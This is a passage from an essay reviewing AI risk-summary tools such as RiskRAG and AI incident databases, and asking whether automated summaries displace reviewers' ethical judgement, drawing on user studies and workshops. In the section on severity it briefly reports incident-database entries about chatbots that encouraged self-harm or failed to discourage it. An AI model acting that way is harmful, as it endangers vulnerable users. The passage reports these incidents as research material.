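| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

A tool that read only model cards would rarely mention fraud, although fraud and other malicious uses account for more than a fifth of the incidents. RiskRAG also draws on incidents, which should help a good deal. Incidents help much less with the last two rows, because those risks are common only in the researchers' lists and rare in both of RiskRAG's sources. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that RiskRAG's coverage of harms to society may be incomplete.

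GPT-4o did most of the sorting for the catalog, and it agreed with people on 84% of a sample of 50 risks from the cards. A difference of a few percentage points could therefore be a classification error, but 4% versus 22% is too large a gap for that. A more serious objection is that the incident column doesn't measure real harm either, only the harm that journalists reported and somebody then submitted to a database.

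*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of six filters that an event must pass through to enter an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm and recognise that an AI system caused it. A record has to exist and reach someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

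The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and an unfair credit score has a 50% chance. The chatbot reply then has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of entering the database, and the credit score has a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶). Shocking chatbot replies would look 34 times as common in the database as unfair credit scores, even if both happened equally often.

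Mengesha and colleagues give credit scoring as one example of where harm rarely gets recorded. They imagine a model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and eventually the lender replaces the system. Harm in hiring rarely gets recorded either, because an applicant whom a model marks down for a gap in her CV receives an ordinary rejection and may never learn that software read her application.

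*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the incidents that reach the media also tend to be surprising or controversial, and that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on reports in English. Only a small fraction of published stories reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions they counted.

News coverage also changes over time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some were gaining a larger share of coverage, some came and went, and others were declining. A decline in coverage does not necessarily mean that the danger is shrinking. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that individual failures may attract less coverage as AI systems become routine. On MIT's tracker, systems that generate video, voices or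 images now account for around half of reported incidents. These incidents are also the easiest to show on a news website, though their actual number has presumably grown too.

The databases can also miss slow harms because they record events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) observes that harm that builds up without a single triggering event, such as the gradual loss of human creativity and critical thinking, is unlikely to appear in them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found a similar gap in 1,331 incidents involving children. Emotional dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce something to report, so the collection probably under-counts them. All of the accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms rather than from children.

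Summarising may then make some of this worse. *CoNewsReader* (2026) reviews research which found that language models tend to under-represent minority and less prominent views when they combine several sources. The OECD's monitor generates each entry from three news articles, so a complaint that appears in only one of them could easily be left out.

Adding companies' legally required filings to a tool's sources would mostly produce more of the risks it already covers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies make to the US financial regulator. The filings covered the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases for system failures, but in only 2% for harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. In one of these societal cases, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news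 outlets by 60 to 80%, and the filings of its parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that type of risk before or afterwards. This is not very surprising, because the law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors.

The researchers' lists look more promising because they cover economic harm, overreliance and loss of human control much better. Rao and colleagues say RiskRAG could use MIT's collection of risks identified by researchers. A strong language model could also suggest slow harms from its general knowledge, since it has presumably learned from the same academic papers. Both approaches would list more risks that have no documented case, and RiskRAG would rank those lower.

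### How serious is a risk?

Incident counts are a poor guide to how much weight a risk deserves, even when a database records every incident. Mengesha and colleagues report that US crashes of automated vehicles that caused injury or damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that the vehicles drove more than three times as far, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. A tool that gave more weight to a risk as its incidents accumulated would treat these vehicles as increasingly dangerous even though they crashed less often per mile.

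One entry can also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. Several were about individual people, but three were broader accounts, including one about a statement from OpenAI on its users. A language model estimated that the 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The OECD's monitor, by contrast, can count one incident twice. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news months later may be recorded as a second incident.

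Some tools, such as IBM's Usage Governance Advisor and RiskLens, therefore ask a language model to rate severity directly. Checking such a rating requires knowing the correct answer. For a pilot published in June 2026, MIT asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to read reports of ten incidents and classify each incident under the five schemes that its tracker uses. One scheme rates the severity of ten types of harm, so each reviewer gave 100 severity ratings. The others cover the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, the cause, the broad type of risk and its subtype.

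MIT measured agreement on severity with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The measure squares the gap between the two ratings, so a pair of 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as a pair of 2 and 3. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts scored 0.31, so their disagreements, measured this way, were 69% as large as chance would have produced. They agreed more on the level of risk under the AI Act, scoring 0.56.

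The experts then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating. MIT compared eight language models' answers with these labels. On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models agreed with the labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other (the human baseline). On the AI Act scheme, four of the eight scored below zero, which is worse than chance. MIT had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the explanations behind the wrong answers and suggest clarifications to the prompt. With five of these added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five schemes.

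That is an encouraging result for a pilot, but MIT made the final comparison on the same ten incidents it had used to improve the prompt. For three of the schemes, relabelling one incident would change the exact-match score by ten percentage points. The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because MIT compared their labels with those the experts had agreed on after discussion, but compared each expert's labels with another individual's. Either expert would probably have matched the agreed labels better than the other individual's. MIT plans a larger study, with some incidents held back from the tuning.

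The choice of model also affects how consistent the ratings are. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average, and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 only 69%. A reviewer using Haiku could get a different rating by running it again. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot checks that an early version of the tracker gave about 20% of incidents a severity rating one or two points away from a person's.

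Newer models are very good at sorting incidents by type. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label the kind of risk, who suffered the harm, where it arose and which organisations were responsible. On 100 incidents, it agreed with a human coder at 0.92 on a related kappa scale. But the labels didn't include severity, which is less a question of fact. Reports usually make clear whether a case is about fraud or discrimination, but how bad it was depends partly on what the reader cares about. MIT's two experts disagreed about severity after reading the same reports with the same instructions. Some of their disagreement probably came from thin reports and different levels of experience, which better evidence and training could reduce. The rest would remain however accurate the model became. If a summary gives the hiring developer only a rating of "Medium", she can't see that two informed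 people might have chosen differently.

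## What ethical judgement in a risk review is, and what would displace it

Ethical judgement has five parts: noticing, imagining, weighing, deciding and answering for the decision. Risk summaries automate much of the noticing, some of the imagining and weighing, and very little of the deciding or answering. When a summary rates a risk "Medium", for example, a language model has done some weighing that the hiring developer would otherwise have done.

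### Five parts of a judgement

People often fail to notice whom a decision affects. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reviews tests of moral sensitivity, the awareness of how one's actions affect others and of what else one could do. In one test, television viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident and then discussed it in an interview that avoided prompting them about ethics. On average they mentioned 3.6 of 11 ethical issues in the reporting and 1.7 of the 6 groups with a stake in it. Someone reviewing a hiring tool has more reason to look for ethical issues and affected groups and would probably do better, but she could still miss several groups.

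Noticing also seems to be a separate ability from working out what is right. Among first-year dental students, scores on tests of the two abilities correlated at 0.51. Among third-years, the correlation was only 0.24 and not statistically significant. The third-years noticed more than the first-years did, so people can probably learn to notice.

However, having the information isn't enough for ethical judgement. Jordan describes a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s who studied photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against recalling the car. The coordinator later wrote that considering people's lives had become "a fairly removed, dispassionate process". A reviewer who reads about a harm in a risk summary may likewise not take it in as something that could happen to somebody.

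That takes imagination. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, discuss how developers fail to imagine who a system will affect and how, and consider it critical to ask the people concerned. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, describe more than 70 workshops in which engineering teams at Google practised this kind of imagination. Each team got a story about its own product in a future setting, and its members played users, regulators, affected communities or people with bad intentions. Lange and colleagues hold that moral imagination starts with realising that one's own view of a situation is limited. A developer doing this for the hiring tool might play an applicant who spent two years caring for a parent and gets a rejection within a minute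 of applying. A summary would reduce this applicant's experience to something like "penalises gaps in employment".

Lange and colleagues also encourage teams to ask whether they are solving the right problem, and sometimes to give up a goal. Risk summaries do less to encourage this because they usually pair risks with remedies, which leads readers to consider how to make the planned use safer rather than whether a machine should sort job applicants at all.

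Weighing means comparing the harms with one another and with the benefits, and a summary that ranks or rates risks does part of this. RiskRAG leaves the decision to the reader, but IBM's Usage Governance Advisor recommends a model.

But some decisions are easy to miss. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software on its own. When it adds a feature, it also determines how long people's data is kept and whether a blind user's screen reader will work. A developer then approves the code, but nobody may have made those choices deliberately. Cheong and colleagues conclude that approving an agent's work is not the same as controlling it. They derived this from philosophical papers and haven't tested it with software teams, but it applies fairly naturally to someone who approves a generated list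 of risks without knowing what the program left out.

A program cannot be accountable for a decision, so accountability always stays with a person, though it can become less clear who that person is. Cheong and colleagues object to phrases such as "the agent decided" because they don't identify who is accountable, and "the summary rated it Medium" has the same problem.

The psychologist J. R. Rest, whose scheme Jordan uses, held that people go back and forth between noticing, judging and acting. Someone weighing the harm to non-native speakers, for example, might think of applicants with dyslexia, whose spelling could cause errors in the same model. If a program supplies the list of issues and a reviewer starts by weighing them, she can still notice others, but only if she treats the list as unfinished.

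### Help, displacement and deskilling

A tool displaces judgement when its output replaces judgement that its user would otherwise have exercised. It helps when its user judges better than she would have without it, or just as well with less drudgery. Both definitions compare what the user did with what she would have done without the tool, so neither depends on how good the summary is.

Automating clerical work, such as merging duplicates or finding the right pages of a system card, usually helps reviewers without displacing their judgement. In the workshops for *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, teams valued coming up with ideas themselves and had more use for AI in the tedious parts of the process. But the boundary between clerical work and judgement is not always clear. A developer looking through a system card for the section on bias may come across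 the pages on prompt injection and think of dishonest applicants for the first time, a chance she loses if a program does the reading for her.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to something outside one's head, as people do when they write a shopping list. It is often harmless, but it displaces judgement when the task was part of making that judgement.

Automation bias is the tendency to make errors by accepting a machine's output without enough checking or by missing what it leaves out. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) discuss both automation bias and offloading as explanations of overreliance, which they define as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. They point out that overreliance is harder to detect in ethical judgements, where no clear benchmark shows which answers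 are correct. Displacement doesn't require an error, since a reviewer can sign a flawless summary without thinking and leave no mistake for anyone to find.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the gradual loss, through disuse, of a skill someone once had. One afternoon of displacement therefore isn't moral deskilling, although many might lead to it. The Ford coordinator's case differs from both, because his concern faded while he was doing the job, with no AI involved.

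Suppose three reviewers at different companies get the same summary for a model that sorts CVs. The summary lists eight real risks but leaves out the one about gaps in employment.

Ruth has reviewed systems for years and would have spent a day on this one without the summary. Instead, she reads the summary, sees nothing wrong with it and signs. The summary has displaced most of the noticing and imagining she would have done. She has also shown automation bias, because she missed that it left out employment gaps. If the summary had included them, there would have been no omission to miss, but it would have displaced just as much.

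Daniel wrote down six risks before he opened the summary. The summary includes five of them, omits employment gaps, and adds three others, so he ends up with nine. The summary helps him here because it adds to his list and he keeps every risk he found himself. It could displace his judgement later if he came to expect it and put less effort into his own lists.

Meera's start-up has no review process, and she would have launched the tool without one. Two of the risks in the summary worry her enough that she asks a recruiter to check a sample of the rejected applications. The summary can't have displaced judgement she wasn't going to exercise, and she has no reviewing skill to lose, but she might never acquire any. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) suggests that the first doctors to work with AI are less likely to lose their skills than later generations, presumably because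 they trained without it. If Meera's company would have hired an experienced reviewer next year but decides not to because of the summary, the summary will have displaced that reviewer's judgement.

Many people are probably like Meera. Lange and colleagues cite research finding that engineers rarely start explicit discussions of ethics themselves, even where people talk openly about technical matters. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about how to engage developers who are not already champions of responsible AI (RAI).

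If Meera had simply signed the summary, her paperwork would have looked the same as Ruth's. An auditor therefore can't detect displacement from the finished document, and needs to know what each reviewer would have done without the tool.

Displacement can also harm one part of judgement and benefit another. Ruth could have spent the day she saved talking to recruiters and rejected applicants, and so imagined the harms better. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a system which frees people to use their judgement elsewhere often deserves priority, but warns that people may always delegate the same narrow skill first, and so lose it. In risk reviews, that skill would most likely be noticing.

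### Why ranking risks is an ethical choice

Ranking two different harms requires a rule for comparing them. Any such rule counts some features of the harms and ignores others. It might count how many people a harm reaches, how bad it is for each of them, or whether they agreed to the risk. The facts about the harms don't determine which features should count, or by how much. So whoever chooses the rule takes a position on what matters, even if they chose it because it was easy to program.

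ISO 31000, an international standard, advises ranking risks by their impact weighted by their likelihood. Likelihood is largely a question of fact, but measuring impact requires a common scale for very different harms, so the rule is less neutral than a risk manager might think.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate AI risks on a scale of this kind. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is $100,000 per death. "Substantial" harm, a lower level, meant 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. Taken literally, the scale values a person ten times as highly at the lower level, which presumably nobody intended. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds within a level may not be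 equivalent, and say they needed some scale to compare such different harms.

Their results also show that a risk's rank depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but 8th when the experts each chose their three greatest concerns. Part of the gap may be because the experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, but chose their concerns from the whole list.

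RiskRAG's rule ranks risks by counting uses and past incidents. In the earlier example of a text generator, if an incident counted as much as one extra use, the rule put misstated facts first and an omitted drug allergy last. The table adds two columns of invented figures for the same three invented risks. One shows how many cases the model would cause in a year, and the other shows how bad one case is, on a scale where a misstated fact scores 1.

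| Invented risk | Uses | Cases a year | Severity of one case | Cases × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates facts | 4 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Disadvantages non-native speakers | 2 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Omits a dangerous drug allergy | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Sorting by severity alone reverses RiskRAG's order. The allergy comes first, the harm to non-native speakers stays second and misstated facts drop to last. A hospital manager who read only the top entry would now prepare for a patient's death instead of for factual errors. But this rule would also put any conceivable death above every lesser harm, however unlikely the death was.

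Multiplying cases by severity, in the spirit of ISO 31000, puts non-native speakers first and the allergy second. That order depends on giving one omitted allergy a severity of 1,000. At 2,000 the two would tie, and above that the allergy would come first. No amount of data about the model would let a reviewer work out how many unfairly rejected applicants are as bad as one dead patient.

Defenders of these tools can accept all this and reply that unaided reviewers rank risks too. A developer who writes three paragraphs about privacy and one line about disability has ranked them, perhaps without realising it. Her colleagues could challenge that ranking more easily if it were printed in front of them. *AI Harmonics* (2025) goes further and ranks the groups that AI might harm, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. This ranking is only an illustration, and users can rearrange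 it. It places "subjects" second from the bottom, below investors. If that category includes people whom an AI system assesses, such as job applicants, the hiring developer can immediately see what she might want to change.

The reply works well against the complaint that software brings values into a process that had none. It is weaker when readers can see the order of the risks but not the reasons for it. They can ask a colleague why she put privacy first, and she may change her mind as she explains. With a list from RiskRAG, they would have only a ranking rule with no stated weights. A visible ranking also makes a difference only if somebody disputes it.

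### The displacement argument

Put as an argument, the worry about risk summaries has three premises:

1. Reviewers who receive a summary do less of the thinking than they otherwise would.
2. Judgement that people exercise less grows weaker.
3. A better list of risks does not make good the loss.

Therefore, risk summaries leave ethical judgement worse off.

The premise about thinking is a claim about displacement across everyone who uses the summaries. Ruth fits it, but Daniel and Meera don't, so whether it is true depends partly on how many reviewers resemble each of them. It also depends on whether people like Ruth use the time they save to think about something else that matters.

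The premise about practice, that people keep up ethical judgement by using it, extends the argument from a single review to a career. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) takes a similar view and proposes structured exercises, based on concrete cases, for people who oversee algorithms. *AI as Teammate* describes how repeated delegation could wear away the skill even if each act of delegation is reasonable. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) describes another way to lose the skill. Decision-makers who see a problem mainly through a tool get little direct experience of the ethical issues, because the tool's designers have already chosen which aspects of the problem appear. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), most of the writing on moral deskilling is conceptual.

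A more modest argument does not depend on this premise. Even if reviewers lost no skill, they would give less thought to the decisions they made with a summary, and a better list of risks might not make up for that.

People can accept the remaining premise, that a better list doesn't make up for the loss, for practical reasons. If a tool fails or misses a new kind of harm, somebody has to be able to manage without it. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are very reliable and the skill is narrow. They think language models are not yet reliable enough to justify a similar loss in critical thinking and judgement, which people need for nearly everything, including checking the models.

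The other reason is that exercising a skill can be valuable for its own sake. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* says that how much deskilling matters among doctors depends on whether medicine is good only because it makes people healthier, or also because practising it has value in itself, including the chance to show care. In a risk review, the question is whether a company owes its job applicants only a fair result, or also a person who has thought about what could happen to them. Someone who thinks that only the result matters could give up the premise once the lists were good enough, while someone who thinks the company also owes applicants that thought would keep it even if the lists were perfect.

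## Whether people review risks better with automated help

The displacement argument begins with the claim that reviewers do less of the thinking themselves when they receive a summary. A direct test would give some reviewers a summary and others only the model's documents and a blank page, then compare what each group noticed, imagined and weighed. Nobody seems to have run quite this test on risk summaries, although researchers have studied critical thinking in other kinds of work. There are a handful of short studies of related tools, but their results depend a good deal on what the researchers compared each tool with, since a summary can easily be more useful than a poor model card and still be less useful than an hour of a reviewer's own thinking.

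The people who built the early tools mostly hoped to make their users think more. In 2023, Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented AHA!, which uses language models and online workers to write examples of how a planned AI system could harm different groups of people. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people who build applications by writing prompts for a language model. The tool shows them reports of incidents that resemble their plan. It also draws a tree that runs from the prompt to possible uses, then to the people each use affects and the harms they might suffer. Users wanted to edit the tree and add to it, and the designers let them, partly because doing so might teach them to spot harms on their own.

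RiskRAG came a year later. It produces a finished document, so it seems more likely to replace its readers' thinking. Its user studies are also the largest of any tool discussed here.

### RiskRAG against an ordinary model card

Rao and colleagues first asked 50 developers, all men living in the US and recruited online, what they thought of the summaries. Each had to imagine using a text generator in hiring, either to rank candidates' assessments or to answer questions about CVs and help filter them. He read about one model, in either a RiskRAG summary or the risk sections of the model's own card, and wrote a short email that asked his manager to approve the model and candidly described its risks. He rated that report, then read and rated the other kind of report for a second model.

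Most of the developers (74%) preferred RiskRAG's report. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, against 3.40 for the card, and 4.08 for offering clear remedies, against 3.08. There was no statistically significant difference in how easy the reports were to understand or in their relevance to the hiring task, where RiskRAG scored 4.27 and the card 4.04. The result on relevance is not surprising, because RiskRAG has to infer a model's uses, and Rao and colleagues suggest adding a tool like Farsight to help with this.

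All of these figures measure opinions about documents, so they don't show whether the emails were any better. The task was also to win approval for a model, which is a slightly odd way to study how people review one.

The second study came closer to a real decision. It involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, who each chose between two models for a media company and then did the same again with a different pair. In one task the model would describe photographs for web pages, and in the other it would write subtitles for broadcasts. Each task went as follows:

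1. The participant read short descriptions of the two models and the intended use, chose a model, explained the choice, and rated their own confidence.
2. They read about a past incident. For photographs, a model had labelled a Black couple as gorillas. For subtitles, a model had invented violent language during long pauses in speech.
3. They read risk reports on the models. In one task these came from RiskRAG, and in the other they were the risk sections of the models' own cards.
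4. They chose again, explained the choice again, and gave a new confidence rating.

Rao and colleagues picked pairs of models with similar strengths and risks, so there was no right choice. Three of the researchers independently scored the explanations that participants wrote after reading the reports. They counted the risks and remedies in each explanation and rated from 1 to 5 how well it argued the trade-offs. Their scores agreed closely.

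Developers and designers gave significantly better explanations with RiskRAG. Both groups named more risks and argued better, and developers also named more remedies. Media professionals scored higher with RiskRAG too, but the difference could have been due to chance.

It is less clear whether RiskRAG improved participants' thinking. Two of the three scores are counts, and participants had the risks and remedies on the page in front of them. Someone who copied four risks from a summary would get the same count as someone who thought of four herself, and RiskRAG's summaries list many risks. A high rating for the argument is harder to get by copying, because participants had to connect the risks to their choice of model. That rating improved for both developers and designers, and the improvement is probably the best evidence that RiskRAG helped anyone reason.

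The study also compares one document with another. Rao and colleagues deliberately chose models whose cards had fairly rich risk sections, which was fair to the cards. Most models on Hugging Face have no such section, so RiskRAG's advantage over what people normally find there may be larger. But someone who reads a good model card is not doing an unaided review in the sense that matters for displacement, because the card already lists some of the risks she would otherwise have to notice herself. The participants had explained their first choices before they saw any report. Scoring those explanations would have given at least a rough picture of what people think of by themselves, but the published comparison covers only the later ones.

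Confidence fell after people read the reports, significantly so among developers and media professionals. Rao and colleagues say it fell further with RiskRAG, and take this as a sign of more careful thinking. Lower confidence could well be healthy when neither model is clearly better. But a larger fall with RiskRAG than with the cards should have appeared as an interaction between the kind of report and the time of the rating, and this was not significant in any of the three groups. Everyone had also just read about the gorilla label or the invented violence, which may have lowered their confidence more than either kind of report did.

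Rao and colleagues found no significant difference between how long participants took to decide with RiskRAG and with the cards. If the summaries had replaced a lot of thinking, one might have expected quicker decisions. But similar times don't rule this out, because participants could have spent the time reading a long table of risks instead of considering who might be hurt.

We also learn little from how often people changed their minds. After reading the RiskRAG reports, 82% of developers switched models, compared with 76% after reading the cards. In a group of 38, that is a difference of two people. Among the 40 designers, the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference of three people. Most people switched whichever report they read, so their first choices can't have been very firm.

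The participants' comments are mixed evidence on whether RiskRAG helped people weigh risks for themselves. One designer liked it because "I can understand easily what is good and what is bad", which praises the layout but also describes someone who relies on the document's assessment. One developer, by contrast, planned to train the teams who would use the model in how to handle sensitive information, which goes beyond choosing from a list. Rao and colleagues saw this sort of detailed deliberation in the comments on RiskRAG but not in those on the cards.

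The studies did not test whether readers notice mistakes. Participants received fixed documents that they had no chance to correct, and nobody removed a serious risk from a summary to see who would notice. The studies therefore can't show how often a reader would miss an omission, as Ruth did.

### Teams with and without AI

A better comparison comes from *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, by Jarod Govers, Sanja Šćepanović and Daniele Quercia, because half of their teams had no AI. (Šćepanović and Quercia also worked on RiskRAG.) Fifty-four people took part in ten workshops, in teams of four to seven. Six teams discussed Salieri, an imaginary chatbot for companionship and emotional support, and four discussed an imaginary system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants. Participants played employees of the company behind the product, listed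 its benefits and risks, and then proposed remedies for the risks.

Most teams followed a structured method. With the Futures Wheel, a team writes a trend, such as chatbot companions becoming common, in the middle of a board and asks what would happen next, and what would follow from that. With Empathy Mapping, the team picks a person and works out what they would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. Two of the chatbot teams started from an empty board instead. The assisted teams had an AI tool beside the board that could suggest ideas, give short hints, group the notes and look up related incidents.

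The table shows how many ideas the teams produced. The totals and the last row are calculated from the published counts and numbers of participants.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Remedies | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| All ideas | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
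| Risks per person | 6.4 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

For the chatbot, the assisted teams produced 48% more ideas. The paper's text gives a 22% increase for the kidney system, but that figure matches the benefits alone (33 against 27). The increase across all three kinds of idea was 41%.

Both percentages overstate how much the tool helped teams find risks. Most of the 119 extra ideas were benefits and remedies, and only 20 were risks. The assisted teams listed 20% more risks for the chatbot and 10% more for the kidney system. But the assisted kidney teams had three more members in total than the teams without AI, and they found slightly fewer risks per person. That comparison is slightly unfair to the larger teams, since people in a group have to wait their turn to speak, but it suggests that the AI helped teams find few extra risks, if any, for the kidney system.

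According to the paper, fewer than 25% of the ideas came directly from the AI. If that held across these five assisted teams, their members wrote at least 285 of the 380 ideas themselves, or at least 9.8 per person. The teams without AI wrote 261, or 10.4 per person. So people with the tool seem to have contributed about as many ideas of their own as people without it, and the AI's suggestions mostly added to those ideas rather than replacing them. This is evidence against the premise that help makes people think less, at least for a tool that responds only when asked. It isn't conclusive, because some of the "human" ideas may have started as hints from the AI, and the count doesn't measure how much thought went into each one.

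Outside raters who worked in law or AI engineering then judged the ideas. For the chatbot, ideas from assisted teams scored higher on six of eight measures, including how plausible they were and how easy to engage with. The gaps were modest. For example, the average severity of the risks was 3.56 out of 5 with AI and 3.30 without. The two measures of creativity showed no consistent gain. For the kidney system, the clear improvements were in how specific the risks were to the product and how effective the remedies were. The raters judged hundreds of ideas, but these came from only three teams per condition for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, so one unusually good team could account for a fair part of the difference.

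Govers and colleagues explain the weaker result for the kidney system by saying that AI amplifies the expertise a team already has. They recruited participants from universities and companies without requiring medical knowledge, and a team that doesn't know how transplant lists work can make little use of a suggestion about them. If that is right, the hiring developer would get more out of a tool if she used it with a recruiter.

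The researchers also noticed that people's own risks were more often about society and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. They got this impression from reading the ideas and did not count them, but it fits the gaps in model cards and incident databases, which rarely include harms to society. If a team did let the AI take over, it would probably lose the risks the tool is worst at supplying.

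The teams were wary of that. An earlier version of the tool had posted an idea of its own every five to seven minutes, and participants called it intrusive and "patronising". The final version offered ideas only on request, and teams mostly asked for them when they had run out of their own or were short of time. One participant found the tool useful but said nobody in the team had wanted to use it before coming up with some ideas themselves. Another feared it was "teaching them not to think". Teams were much happier to let it organise their notes.

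Automated help is most worrying when people are short of time. One participant reported that when a team used the AI in a hurry, its members became "less critical of what the tool said". This is a single remark, and nobody measured how many bad suggestions were accepted. But it is consistent with automation bias, and company risk reviews are more likely to be rushed than workshops.

Oddly, after the chatbot workshops, participants who had used AI said they would be more comfortable using Salieri or recommending it to a close friend or relative (an average of 2.74 out of 5, against 1.97 without AI). They were also less anxious about being responsible for the chatbot (1.77 against 2.47) and more confident that they could assess its risks (3.80 against 3.03). There were no significant differences for the kidney system.

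Govers and colleagues treat these changes, including lower anxiety, as improvements. But a risk reviewer should be as worried as the product warrants, and the study cannot show which group came closer to that. The assisted teams had just listed more than twice as many benefits, which may be enough to make a chatbot seem more appealing. One participant felt more confident because "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks", although the participants were playing those roles themselves and nobody had built any safeguards during the workshop.

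It would be a real problem if a tool for finding risks reliably made people view the system they were checking more favourably. The evidence for this comes from only six teams reviewing one imaginary chatbot, and RiskRAG's readers instead became less sure of their choices. The two studies differed in what they asked and when. Rao and colleagues asked about confidence in choosing a model, right after participants had read an alarming story, while the workshop teams had spent the last stage of their session writing remedies.

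### Tools that leave the writing to people

Some tools give their users material to think about but leave them to write down the harms. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for teams with both technical and non-technical staff. A developer sets out the plan for an AI system in blocks, one for each stage from defining the problem to collecting feedback. A product manager and a designer then go through the blocks with a checklist of questions, such as how the training might go wrong. They can also invent people whom the system might affect, and a language model writes concerns about the plan from those people's point of view. In the paper's example, a product manager reviewing a film recommender creates a teenage film fan and realises for herself that the recommendations need to suit the viewer's age.

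Wu and colleagues tested AI LEGO with 18 people from industry, in six teams of one developer, one product manager and one designer. The scenarios came from real entries in the AI Incident Database, with the names removed. Each reviewer worked alone, in three rounds of about 15 minutes, and stopped when they had no more ideas. Reviewers found an average of 1.9 harmful design choices in the round where they had only Google Docs and a standard table for listing harms, and 5.6 with the full version of AI LEGO, a 195% increase.

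Two of the researchers then rated the harms without knowing which tool had been used to find them. The harms found with AI LEGO scored significantly higher for likelihood, but the median was 3 out of 4 with both tools. They weren't rated more severe, but a real difference would have been hard to detect because the two raters initially agreed so little about severity (a kappa of 0.30, about as low as that of MIT's two experts).

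This is closer to a comparison with unaided review than anything in the RiskRAG studies, since the reviewers using Google Docs had only a plan and an empty table. The effect is also very large for a tool that writes none of the answers. However, the full version differs from Google Docs in its layout and checklist as well as its invented people. Wu and colleagues also tested a version without the invented people, but the significant gain in harms identified that they report is for the full version over Google Docs. The language model's own contribution is therefore uncertain, although most of the non-technical participants gave it the credit.

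A good form may provide some of the benefit of an AI risk summary without any AI. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which teams filled in one of three existing questionnaires about an imaginary system, such as a video chatbot that held first interviews with job candidates. The paper concludes that such questionnaires could help people imagine harms and reduce them. Comparing a risk summary only with a blank page may therefore be too weak a test. The hiring developer's company could instead give her a list of good questions to answer herself.

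Tang and colleagues also asked the 21 users of RiskLens to work without help first. Each user chose a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. The users then looked at the incidents and scenarios that the system offered, and could revise their diagrams. They rated their revised plans higher than their original ones on all 11 measures, from completeness to rigour.

These ratings are weak evidence, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. The study had no control group, and only the participants judged their plans. People tend to think their second attempt is better than their first, so the participants might also have preferred their second attempt if they had spent an hour with a search engine instead.

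While working, one participant said they had started with a short list of bias, misinformation and job losses, "kind of from my intuition", and adjusted the scores after seeing real cases. Another said their first judgement had been a gut feeling, but they then found that the incidents and their sources could justify it. "It made my decision feel more defensible," they said. This could mean that the evidence improved the judgement, or that it only provided sources to support a judgement that hadn't changed.

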